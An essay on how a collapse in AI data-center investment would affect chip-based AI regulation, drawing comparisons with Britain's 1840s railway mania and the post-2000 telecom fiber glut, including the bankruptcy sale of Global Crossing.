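# What an AI infrastructure bust would do to compute-based governance

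## How rules built on AI chips work, and what would count as a bust

Compute-based governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the specialized chips on which companies train and run it. Governments do this by measuring the processing power, or compute, that goes into a model, restricting who may buy or rent the chips, or tracking the data centers that house them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

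Governments wrote these rules during an investment boom, while chips were scarce and only a handful of companies could pay for the largest training runs. An AI infrastructure bust is a collapse in that investment, with widespread defaults or sales below cost. A bust could weaken the rules by making compute cheap and spreading it among new owners. It could also make the rules easier to apply, because fewer companies would be able to build.

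### Why regulators look to compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and regulators have no good way to measure talent. But chips are physical goods, and while one user runs a job on a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) derives from this difference four properties that make compute a good target for policy: regulators can detect it, withhold it and count it, and very few firms supply it.

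Detection is possible because the largest training runs need a cluster, which is many chips linked by a fast network so they can work on one job. In early 2024 such clusters held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of US households. They sit in industrial buildings that need permits, cooling and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside a factory. Finding a data center also does not reveal which models run inside it.

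Withholding access to chips works because a developer must either own chips or rent them from someone who does. Whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, by disconnecting the machine if necessary.

Counting is a matter of multiplication. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the compute that goes into a training run is:

number of chips × top speed of each chip in operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

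A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the first threshold, running at 40% of its top speed, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the second. This calculation doesn't involve price, so a bust would change how many people could afford a given training run but not how many operations the run required.

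As for supply, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the kind of chip on which most AI models are trained. They rated compute high on all four properties, and gave no other input a high rating on any of them. Data and algorithms did worst on how easily they can be detected, and talent did worst on how easily it can be counted.

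A bust would affect some of these ratings more than others. A chip performs the same number of operations per second whoever owns it, and an idle data center still shows up on a satellite image, though it draws less power and gives off less heat. Whoever holds the chips can withhold access to them, and a wave of defaults would change who holds them. Supply chain concentration applies only to new chips. TSMC and Nvidia control the supply of those, but they have much less control over chips already in data centers, which a new owner can rent out or resell.

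Compute-based rules also depend on frontier training, the training of the largest and most capable models, being expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national and international institutions modelled on nuclear controls. It assumes that frontier training needs infrastructure so visible and expensive that regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if, for example, better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need. A crash in the price of compute is not among Belfield's examples, but it would strain the same assumption. It would also weaken the scheme's main incentive, which is access to scarce chips in return for compliance, because that access is worth less when sellers cannot find enough buyers.

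### The three main tools

A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is a proxy for capability, which nobody can measure until the model exists.

Controls on buying or renting AI chips limit who can use them. Export controls block the sale of advanced chips to particular countries or require a license for it. Rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers are meant to keep buyers blocked by export controls from renting the chips instead.

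A government can use tracking to learn where large clusters are and who runs them. The sources include compulsory reports, cloud companies' billing records and electricity use. Some proposals would add a registry to track each chip from manufacture to disposal.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. (A new administration had already revoked the US order in January 2025.) Billing records cover one cloud company at a time and miss machines that a developer owns. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Meters inside the chip would be harder to evade, but according to one estimate that Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another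 four years to spread widely. Most chips that changed hands in a bust in the next few years would therefore lack them.

The tools therefore depend heavily on a known company that keeps records, answers letters and has something to lose. Microsoft fits that description, but a bankrupt data-center operator or the buyer of its equipment may not.

### Four events that people call a bust

Commentators use "bust" to mean a fall in the share prices of AI companies, a withdrawal of credit from the firms that build data centers, a glut of compute, or a halt in orders for new chips. These often happen together but don't have to, and they affect chip-based rules in different ways.

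A fall in share prices does not change who owns the computing clusters, and it need not mean that the technology is slowing. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Leicht points out that investors cannot buy AI progress itself, only things loosely connected with it, and that many of their bets exclude one another. For instance, markets had bet both that a few countries would host the whole world's computing and that every country would need its own. Leicht expects the biggest developers to come through a correction better than most, since much of their compute is already paid for or committed. A crash could still weaken compute-based governance through politics. Leicht fears that officials who had heard forecasts of rapid progress would take a crash as proof that the forecasters were wrong, and that support for strict safety rules would then decline.

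Lending can fall sharply while construction continues. In October, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit on AI. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) put new AI debt worldwide at $23 billion in September, down from $113 billion in June. But the largest chip buyers are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have large cash flows of their own. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董), a Chinese article on tightening credit for data centers, reported that no major deal had been withdrawn and that the hyperscalers still expected to spend about $700 billion in the year. A tech bust could also spread to lenders and set off a credit crisis, which *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) treats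 as a separate event.

In a glut, suppliers offer more compute than customers will take at a price that covers its cost. There were signs of one in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raised the possibility that some developers had committed to more servers than they could use. But falling rents alone are weak evidence of a glut, because older chips lose value whenever newer ones do the same work for less. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the rent of an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Investment was booming throughout that period.

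A halt in chip orders would hit Nvidia and TSMC first. Chips already in use would keep working, and their rental prices might even hold up, since no new supply would be coming. Orders can also continue into a glut, because buyers commit to chips and buildings long before they know what customers will pay.

The least obvious of these combinations is a credit squeeze that makes compute more expensive. As an invented example, suppose that data centers now rent out 100 units of compute, that builders plan to have 130 running next year, and that customers will then want 120 at today's rent. If every project goes ahead, 10 units stand idle and rents fall. If lenders turn down enough projects to hold supply at 110, customers compete for scarce compute and rents rise. Rents stay high only as long as demand does. Many customers are AI start-ups that also depend on investors' money, and if the same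 loss of confidence cut total demand to 95, the 110 units would be too many. So a bust that begins with lenders could bring a year or more of expensive compute before any cheap compute, or it could never lead to a glut.

### Two opposed chains of cause and effect

The danger to compute-based governance starts when a borrower defaults. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is a financial bubble, points out that a data center's financing may assume many years of heavy use, while its chips go out of date much sooner. If the rent then doesn't cover the debt, ownership or control can pass to the lenders. Some contracts provide for this explicitly. According to McNulty's *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (2026), lenders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have the right to take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it to others until they recover their money.

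In theory, compute would then become cheaper. Once a cluster exists, its owner gains from any rent above the cost of power, staff and repairs, whatever the cluster cost to build. With many owners in that position, rents could fall a long way, and organizations that could never have built a cluster could hire one for a few months. More developers would then be able to train large models than the five to ten Belfield had in mind. Meanwhile, AI companies would have less money for safety work, which they fund from the same revenue and investment as their other work. A fall in share prices or a loss of funding could cause this even if compute did not become cheaper.

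A bust could instead leave AI in fewer hands. Feeley expects companies with strong credit ratings and their own power supply to survive and buy up the rest at a discount. The companies that fail would be neoclouds, newer and often heavily indebted companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. There would also be fewer frontier training runs, if a reader who commented on Todd's newsletter post about a possible crash in AI stocks is right. The reader argued that compute and algorithms have improved exponentially because the money and people going into them have grown exponentially, and that a crash would break that growth.

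A rough check using figures from Sastry and colleagues, which end in 2023, supports the reader's point about compute. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, a fourfold rise each year. GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, or by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 annually. The remaining growth, close to threefold a year, came mainly from spending more on larger clusters. If spending merely stopped growing, the largest runs would therefore take two years or more to double in size, instead of six months. The figures don't show what would happen to algorithms, which researchers might go on improving with whatever chips they had.

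The two sequences are partly compatible, because they concern training runs of different sizes. A bust could reduce the number of companies working at the frontier while letting many more groups train models as large as the frontier models of a few years earlier. Belfield puts the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. After a bust, a regulator concerned only with the largest models might have an easier job, while one responsible for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP might have many more developers to oversee.

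Governments would also respond to a bust. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that Washington might react to a crash by imposing new export controls on advanced chips to hold back its rivals. Leicht's account of lost credibility suggests that safety rules could weaken. Both could happen, since export controls and safety rules have different supporters.

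No past bust has tested rules of this kind. The US chip controls date only from October 2022, and spending on AI infrastructure has climbed since then. The evidence has to come from comparisons with earlier overbuilding, which show who ended up with the assets and at what price, and from calculations of what a training run would cost at lower chip rents. The comparisons need particular care where the assets age differently. Telecom companies laid far too much optical fiber before the crash of the early 2000s, and it was still useful when demand caught up. GPUs stay useful for much less time. McNulty cites a failure rate of roughly 9% a year in data centers. At that rate, and without repairs or replacements, a cluster would lose more than a third of its chips in five years, even before newer chips made the rest uneconomic to run.

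## Britain's railways after the mania of the 1840s

In the mid-1840s, British investors paid for far more railway than the country could yet fill with passengers and goods. People often cite this boom, the Railway Mania, when they argue that bubbles can do some good. In the usual version, which Harford (2025) gives in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, share prices soared, some investors lost heavily, and Britain got its railways. The three historians Harford consulted took a less favourable view. The parts of this history relevant to compute-based governance are who owned the lines after the crash, what they charged, and whether the state could still control them.

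### From boom to crash

A railway company needed an Act of Parliament for each line, mainly because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. The mileage that Parliament authorized each year is therefore a good measure of the boom. These figures come from Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*:

| Year | Miles authorized | Investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
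|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 1,918 |

Railway spending peaked in 1847 at 7.3% of GDP by Odlyzko's figures, more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites an estimate of 6.7%.

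Railway investment continued to rise after share prices began to fall. Odlyzko's index of established lines fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849, and Campbell and Turner's index fell by 66% from its peak to April 1850. Yet investment in 1847 was more than three times the 1845 level. A line took several years to build after Parliament approved it, and by the time shareholders lost their enthusiasm, companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return looked better than abandoning it for none. Even the financial panic of autumn 1847 had little effect on construction.

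Odlyzko estimates that railway companies had built about 60% of almost 12,000 authorized miles by 1852. That total appears to include about 2,000 miles that were open before the boom. The network grew by about 5,300 miles from 1843 to 1852, compared with about 9,800 miles authorized between 1844 and 1848. On that count, about 46% of the new mileage was still unbuilt by 1852, though some of it may have opened later.

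The lines that did open earned much less than their promoters had forecast. According to Odlyzko, construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue came in 30 to 40% below forecast, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. The official forecasts had promised a return of only about 7% to begin with. With a revenue shortfall of 35%, these figures imply a return of:

7% × 0.65 × (0.50 ÷ 0.60) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.5%

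Dividends ended up close to that. Campbell and Turner found that dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850. The match is partly luck, since the dividend figures also cover older lines.

### Larger companies, and more of them

Railway companies merged on a large scale. By Campbell and Turner's count, 44 companies in 1843 had become 25 by 1850, and the average length of their lines had risen from 36 miles to 153. The largest, the London and North Western, combined the London and Birmingham, the Grand Junction, the Liverpool and Manchester and several others. By the end of 1850 it had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England.

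But 37 new companies were also running trains by then, bringing the total to 62. The leading companies didn't gain a larger share of the network either. The mileages that Campbell and Turner list add up to about 35% of the network for the five largest companies in 1843, and about the same share for the five largest established companies in 1850. The leading companies had become much bigger, but the network had more than tripled. Campbell and Turner cite other research showing that the share of the top five changed little even up to 1912. The decisive consolidation came in 1923, when legislation put almost all the remaining companies into four groups.

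The push to merge also began before the crash. In January 1844 Samuel Laing, the official in charge of railways at the Board of Trade, predicted that the country's main lines would end up in "six or eight great systems". Competition gave companies a strong reason to combine. Campbell and Turner measured competition by removing each stretch of line from the network in turn and calculating the shortest alternative route. The share of stretches with no alternative fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850. The London and South Western, for example, had held a monopoly on the 80 miles from London to Southampton, but by 1850 a passenger could go most of the way with the Great Western and travel only eight miles further in total.

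Established companies responded by building as well as merging. In 1850 they faced no outside competitor on an average of 66% of their routes. Campbell and Turner calculate that the figure would have been 55% if the companies had merged but built nothing, and 46% if they had done neither. This assumes that rivals would have built the same lines, which seems fair given how many schemes Parliament was approving. It therefore made sense for each company to expand, even though their combined expansion ruined their returns.

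Besides merging, large companies leased smaller ones for long terms, guaranteeing the smaller companies' shareholders a fixed dividend and bearing the risk that traffic would fall short. Odlyzko finds that the shareholders of acquired lines did well in almost all cases, as did investors in bonds and preference shares. The ordinary shareholders of the acquiring companies took the losses. Because companies had raised so much of their money from shareholders, they could cut dividends without defaulting, and the lines stayed with people who already ran railways.

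Passengers gained from the mania. Between 1843 and 1850 the established companies' average first-class fare fell from 2.6 to 2.2 pence a mile and their third-class fare from 1.2 to 0.9 pence. Consumer prices fell by about 10% over the same years, so the real reduction was smaller. Passenger numbers rose from 24 million in 1842 to 67 million in 1850, but track grew faster than traffic, and many new lines ran through thinly populated districts. Revenue per mile of track fell by 27% from 1845 to 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856.

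### What happened to the regulator

The British government had begun to back away from regulating railways before the boom was fully under way. In 1844 William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, proposed to cap railway shareholders' returns and to let the government buy companies that earned too much. Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller (2024), in *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices*, describe how Gladstone gave way after the companies protested, delaying both powers for at least 21 years and limiting them to new lines. They also find that days with news of this and other liberalizing laws accounted for 58.7% of the rise in railway share prices up to August 1845. This association suggests, but does not prove, that the government's retreat contributed to the boom.

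Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, the Treasury could eventually lower the fares on a new line if the line's profits had averaged at least 10% of its capital over three years, but it then had to guarantee the company profits of 10% of capital. It could instead buy the line for 25 times its average annual profit. Either step required a further Act of Parliament.

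The crash made the first power nearly useless, because with dividends at 2.7% very few lines could come near the 10% trigger. It made the second, the option to buy lines, cheaper to use. For a line that had cost £1 million to build, the state would have paid £2.5 million if the line earned 10% a year and £750,000 if it earned 3%, unless an arbitrator added something for its prospects. But the state could not use the option before 1866, and the companies were still privately owned when they were grouped in 1923.

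The Act also imposed a duty that applied almost at once. Companies had to run at least one train each way every weekday at no more than a penny a mile, with seats, protection from the weather and an average speed of at least 12 miles an hour. The duty covered every new company and any older company that returned to Parliament for more powers. Established companies did so repeatedly during the boom, so overbuilding must have extended the duty to much of the older network.

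Parliament was much less willing to let officials decide which lines the country needed. In 1844 a Railway Board began vetting schemes, aiming to ration them and produce a single national network. Campbell and Turner report that Parliament ignored 35.5% of the board's recommendations. The board lasted until July 1845, the month Odlyzko's share index peaked. In the next session, Parliament authorized a record 4,538 miles of railway.

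In August 1846, after both Houses of Parliament had called for a new railway board, the government introduced a bill to create one, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The resulting Commissioners of Railways took over the Board of Trade's railway powers and were to receive wider ones in a later Act. Their head, Edward Strutt, wanted to intervene on tolls and fares, and The Spectator criticized this in February 1847 because no reason had been given for it. Railway promoters and landowners opposed his bill, and he withdrew it.

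In a March 1848 debate recorded in Hansard, one member complained that the commissioners cost £12,000 a year, when the Board of Trade had done the work for about £3,300. George Hudson, a leading railway promoter who also sat in the Commons, said they had cut an anonymous letter about one of his trains out of *The Times* and asked the company to explain it. Gladstone thought Parliament had made a great error by creating the body before deciding what it would control. The Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that the commissioners had handled twice as much business in 1847 as the Board of Trade had in 1845. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1851* returned the commissioners' powers to the Board of Trade.

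Hudson's misleading accounts came to light in 1849. The 1844 Act allowed the Treasury to inspect a railway's books, but only from three years before the purchase option opened, which meant 1863 at the earliest.

The crash gave the commissioners one new task before they were abolished. The Abandonment of Railways Act 1850 allowed a company to apply to them for permission to give up an authorized line, without seeking another Act of its own. The Board of Trade took over this task too, so the state kept a formal role in winding up failed projects.

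The duties that Parliament had written into law survived the crash, but its attempts to plan the network did not. Historians differ on whether the state's control weakened. Bailey argues that the basic pattern of price regulation that Gladstone began in 1844 lasted until the 1960s. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, says that relaxed regulation and opaque accounting made possible a later boom that added about as much track as the one in the 1840s. They can both be right, because Bailey is writing about fares and Odlyzko about how companies raised money and expanded.

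The crash probably explains little of this. Gladstone gave way in 1844, the Railway Board closed in 1845, and the commissioners failed to get their powers in 1847, all before share prices reached their lowest point. But the slump strengthened the case for saving public money, the main argument against the commissioners in 1848.

### Limits of the comparison

Revenue per mile took eleven years to recover from the overbuilding, but railway owners could wait because track, unlike an AI chip, lasts for decades. Odlyzko notes that investors in the 1840s expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles of line within about six years, and that the network did eventually reach about 24,000 miles, in the early 1920s.

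A buyer also could not move a railway to another country, as it can with GPUs. Most of the money had gone into land, earthworks, bridges and tunnels, so whoever took over a British line had to run it in the same place, under the same Parliament. The duty to run cheap trains also applied to leased lines, so a company could not avoid it by leasing a line from someone else.

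## Telecom fiber after 2000

Britain's railway companies got through their crash by cutting dividends, but many American telecom companies defaulted. They had borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build long-distance fiber networks, and the expected traffic didn't appear. Courts and creditors then had to find new owners for networks that government agencies and large companies relied on. The 2002 bankruptcy of the undersea cable company Global Crossing is the closest precedent for a distressed sale of an AI cluster that a government considers strategic.

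### How the glut arose

Carriers built for internet traffic that supposedly doubled every three months, or every hundred days. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that a trade association traced this claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, a large US carrier, and an April 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce. The department took its number from a company white paper with data only up to 1996. Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010) quotes the department crediting the estimate to UUNET, WorldCom's internet business, which sold internet capacity. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US telecom networks, believed a similar figure. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes him as writing that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

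Traffic doubled about every three months in 1995 and 1996, rising a hundredfold over the two years. After that it roughly doubled each year. Doubling every three months would have meant a 16-fold rise each year, eight times the real rate.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. In a May 2000 talk, UUNET's chief scientist claimed steady tenfold growth every year, but the slides showed sevenfold growth (Odlyzko 2002, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*). Odlyzko worked backwards from the size of UUNET's network in mid-1997 and found that, at the claimed rate, the company would have had the equivalent of only about 2,000 miles of 1.5-megabit line in mid-1994, too little for a single coast-to-coast connection.

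Carriers also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, by Odlyzko's figures, the internet used only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Voice calls used 45% and were growing by 10%, and private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40%. If those rates had held for four years, total demand would have reached:

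0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 4 times the 1997 level

That agrees with Odlyzko's estimate of what had happened by the end of 2001. If internet traffic had doubled every hundred days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

Over the same four years, US carriers increased their miles of long-distance fiber fivefold. Engineers also improved wavelength multiplexing, which sends many signals down one fiber at slightly different wavelengths of light, and multiplied what each fiber could carry by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew fourfold. Anyone who believed that traffic was doubling every hundred days would have thought a 500-fold increase too small. By late 2002, average traffic on all US internet backbones was about 300 gigabits a second, and a single fiber with the latest equipment could carry 800.

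### Loans from the companies that sold the equipment

Congress opened the telephone business to more competition in 1996, and new carriers borrowed to build networks. The industry's total liabilities rose rapidly until 2000, according to *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future* (Gabriel, 2002), a paper from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

Some of the credit came from equipment makers, which lent customers the money to buy their products. Lucent, one of the largest makers, had $7.2 billion in customer-financing commitments in March 2000, according to the magazine CFO, or about 19% of its sales in the previous financial year. Other figures for 2000 range from $5.7 billion in eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* to $8.1 billion in IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*. US accounting rules required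 companies to disclose little about these loans, which may explain why the figures differ. Nortel, a Canadian rival, had $4.1 billion of such commitments at the end of 2000.

These loans inflated sales during the boom and exposed the lenders to losses when it ended. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Euromoney reported that Lucent had given Winstar, a broadband company, a $2 billion credit line before Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud, including a $125 million software sale to Winstar that Lucent had recorded improperly.

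A judge also ordered Lucent to pay Winstar $244 million. CFO reported that Winstar's lawyers thought the ruling might make new law on when a supplier that lends to its customer counts as an insider. An insider may have to return payments it received up to 12 months before a bankruptcy, compared with three months for other creditors. A supplier that supports its customers' borrowing, as Nvidia has done for some buyers of its chips, faces a similar risk of losing more than future orders if a customer fails.

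Gabriel reports that telecom companies accounted for 13.3% of the value of all corporate bond defaults in 2000 and 25.8% in 2001, more than any other industry. New orders for communications equipment fell from about $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001, and by 2002 the factories making it were running at about 55% of capacity.

### How much of the fiber was in use

A fiber carries nothing until a carrier attaches equipment to send, amplify and receive light, which engineers call lighting it. Gabriel estimated in June 2002 that US carriers had lit only 2 to 5% of their fiber. The research firm TeleGeography, whose figures Laser Focus World published in early 2003, estimated that 10% of fibers carried traffic and that carriers used only 10% of the available wavelengths on those. Together these imply that about 1% of potential capacity was in use. In Europe the figure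 was 1.8%. Undersea cables had less room to spare, because they can power only a limited number of amplifiers:

| Undersea routes | Lit capacity (terabits per second) | Potential capacity | Share lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Asia | 1.1 | 30.6 | 4% |
| North to South America | 0.28 | 4.9 | 6% |
| Across the Pacific | 1.3 | 7.0 | 19% |
| Across the Atlantic | 2.7 | 12.3 | 22% |

These percentages exaggerate the waste. Once a company has paid for the right of way and dug the trench, extra strands of fiber cost very little, so it makes sense to lay far more than anyone needs at first. Gabriel argued that dark fiber was not a bandwidth glut, because laying the cable was only about 5% of the cost of a working line. On this view, a shortage might soon follow, since carriers had almost stopped lighting new fiber.

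But even the equipment that carriers had paid for was mostly idle. One analyst estimated that traffic used only 5 to 15% of the internet backbone capacity that was ready for use. Carriers kept some of the spare capacity deliberately, to cover breakdowns and peaks in internet traffic, which can reach three or four times the normal level. The rest was idle because about 40 companies were running parallel backbones and had prepared for growth that never came.

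Gabriel says competition drove prices to unprecedented lows. By late 2002, according to Odlyzko's figures, a bulk buyer could get backbone capacity for about $150 a month per megabit per second. At that price, an internet provider paid about $3 a month to carry a broadband household's long-distance traffic. Carrying all US backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion a year, while businesses spent about $15 billion on internet connections.

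### The sale of Global Crossing

Global Crossing spent $7 billion on a network that linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002). The price in that headline is twice what regulators later recorded. The company's stock-market value peaked at about $48 billion, and it owed $12.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002.

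Its cables were important to the United States as well as to the company's creditors. According to the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2003), two of them provided about 26% of the 2001 capacity on transatlantic cables that landed in the United States. Three others provided about 30% of the capacity on cables between the United States and the rest of the Americas.

Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia), which Singapore's government owned, first offered $750 million for 79% of Global Crossing. Creditors rejected the offer and tried an auction, but the business kept deteriorating. A financial adviser told the court that only three credible bids had come in, according to CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less*. In August the creditors accepted $250 million from the same two companies for 61.5%. The value of the whole company implied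 by the offers had fallen 57% in just over six months, from about $950 million to about $407 million.

Creditors kept the other 38.5% of the shares and received $300 million in cash and $200 million in new secured notes. At the price per share the buyers had paid, the package was worth about $660 million, or five cents per dollar of debt.

The buyers then needed clearance from two US government bodies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury runs, reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for national security risks. The president can block a purchase if there is credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security, according to a note by the law firm WilmerHale (2003). The FCC had to approve any change in control of the company's radio licenses and its licenses to land undersea cables.

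Some US officials opposed the sale because of Hutchison's ties to China's government, according to Light Reading's *Finances are moving along, but a hoped-for buyout may be delayed*. IDT, a rival carrier, announced its own bid for the assets in February 2003 and also argued that the Asian purchase raised national-security issues, Converge Digest reported. The review led Hutchison to withdraw on April 30, 2003. The purchase agreement allowed either buyer to take over the other's half, so ST Telemedia doubled its investment to the full $250 million, and the price stayed the same.

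ST Telemedia still had to satisfy the security agencies. The FCC delayed its decision during the negotiations, at the request of the Justice Department and the FBI. On September 19, 2003, the president told Congress that he would not block the purchase, and five days later the companies signed an agreement with the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security and the FBI. The FCC approved the transfer on October 8, 14 months after the court had approved the sale, on condition that the new company comply with the agreement.

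### What the buyer had to accept

The agreement, which the FCC published after its *Organizational Charts* for the new company, required the company to keep its US network equipment in the country, control it from operations centers there, and store US customers' communications and billing records there. ST Telemedia could nominate eight of the ten directors, but half of its nominees had to be US citizens with security clearances, and the agencies could reject any of them. One of these security directors had to approve purchases of routers, servers and network software, unless the company agreed on simpler procedures with the Department of Homeland Security.

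An outside auditor, whom the agencies could reject, had to check compliance every year. Agents could inspect any part of the US network with 30 minutes' notice. The company had to send the agencies a description of its network every quarter and keep records of its communications with its owner about equipment purchases and security. If it broke the terms, the government could go to court for an order to comply, bar the company from federal contracts or ask the FCC to revoke its licenses.

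These powers are far stronger than the letters and self-reported figures that current AI rules depend on. But they were meant to limit foreign influence. The company could have the agreement suspended once no foreign owner controlled the company or held 10% or more of it, unless the agencies objected within 30 days. An American buyer of the same cables would also have needed the FCC's approval, but CFIUS would have had no foreign purchase to review, and the agencies would probably have asked for much less.

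The FCC warned that some of the provisions it had approved, if broadly applied, "would have significant consequences for the telecommunications industry", and said it would consider later agreements case by case.

Global Crossing's financial distress gave both the government and the company some leverage. The company had few other buyers, so it had good reason to accept terms that a healthy company might have refused. But it also told the FCC that it might have to cut services and staff without the sale, and Senator Charles Schumer wrote in support of the deal because it would keep more than 1,000 American jobs. A government that blocks the sale of a failing company may have to deal with its closure.

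### The Chinese purchase of Asia Global Crossing

Global Crossing's Asian subsidiary, Asia Global Crossing, filed for bankruptcy on November 17, 2002, with $2.6 billion in debt, and planned to sell its 24,200-mile undersea network for $120 million in cash. The buyer was Asia Netcom, a new venture between the Chinese state-owned carrier China Netcom and two investment firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asia Global Crossing Files for Bankruptcy*. It was the first such purchase by a carrier from mainland China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China Netcom buys Asia Global Crossing assets*. A US bankruptcy court approved the sale on January 29, 2003, ten weeks after the filing.

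The sale excluded one important asset, the subsidiary's stake in a cable between the United States and Japan. That cable had a US landing license and had entered bankruptcy separately in July 2002. A different court approved its sale to another buyer, Pivotal Telecom, which then had to apply to the FCC for the license. The separate bankruptcy may fully explain why the cable was left out, so its exclusion doesn't prove that the license kept it from a Chinese buyer. In Washington, Hutchison's ties to China's government endangered its bid for half of a controlling stake in the parent company. At the same time, a company that China's government owned outright was buying most of the parent's Asian network through a New York court.

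### Who gained, and for how long

Buyers of bankrupt networks could do very well. China Netcom bought out its partners in 2004 and agreed in 2006 to sell Asia Netcom to a group of investment funds for about $402 million, according to Converge Digest. The sale price was more than three times the original cash price, though China Netcom had also paid for its partners' shares and the company had upgraded the network. In less than four years, the cables had passed from a US-listed company to a Chinese state carrier and then to financial investors.

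Companies that used a lot of bandwidth also gained. Odlyzko advised thinking of long-distance fiber as a free resource from 2002 onward, and expected more customers to own their networks instead of buying service from a carrier. An internet company with enough traffic could buy or lease dark fiber and add its own equipment. It would pay little for the overbuilt fiber but full price for the equipment to light it.

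Gabriel's shortage did not arrive quickly. *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) cites a May 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Why the glut in fiber lines remains huge". The persistent glut is unsurprising. US carriers were using 1% of potential capacity, and with traffic growing by 85 to 100% a year, a rough calculation suggests they would have needed about seven years to fill their fiber, even without laying more or improving the equipment. At the same growth rate, the Atlantic cables would have filled in two to two and a half years.

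Odlyzko found smaller surpluses of optical and routing equipment than of fiber, and thought obsolescence would make them less of a problem. Carriers replace old equipment, so a surplus of it shrinks even when demand is weak. GPUs resemble this equipment more than they resemble fiber because their useful lives are short, so cheap compute from surplus GPUs would probably last a few years at most. The closest thing to dark fiber in an AI bust would be an empty data center with a power connection. It could stay useful for many years and make the next round of building easier if it sold cheaply, but it would need new chips before anyone could train a model in it.

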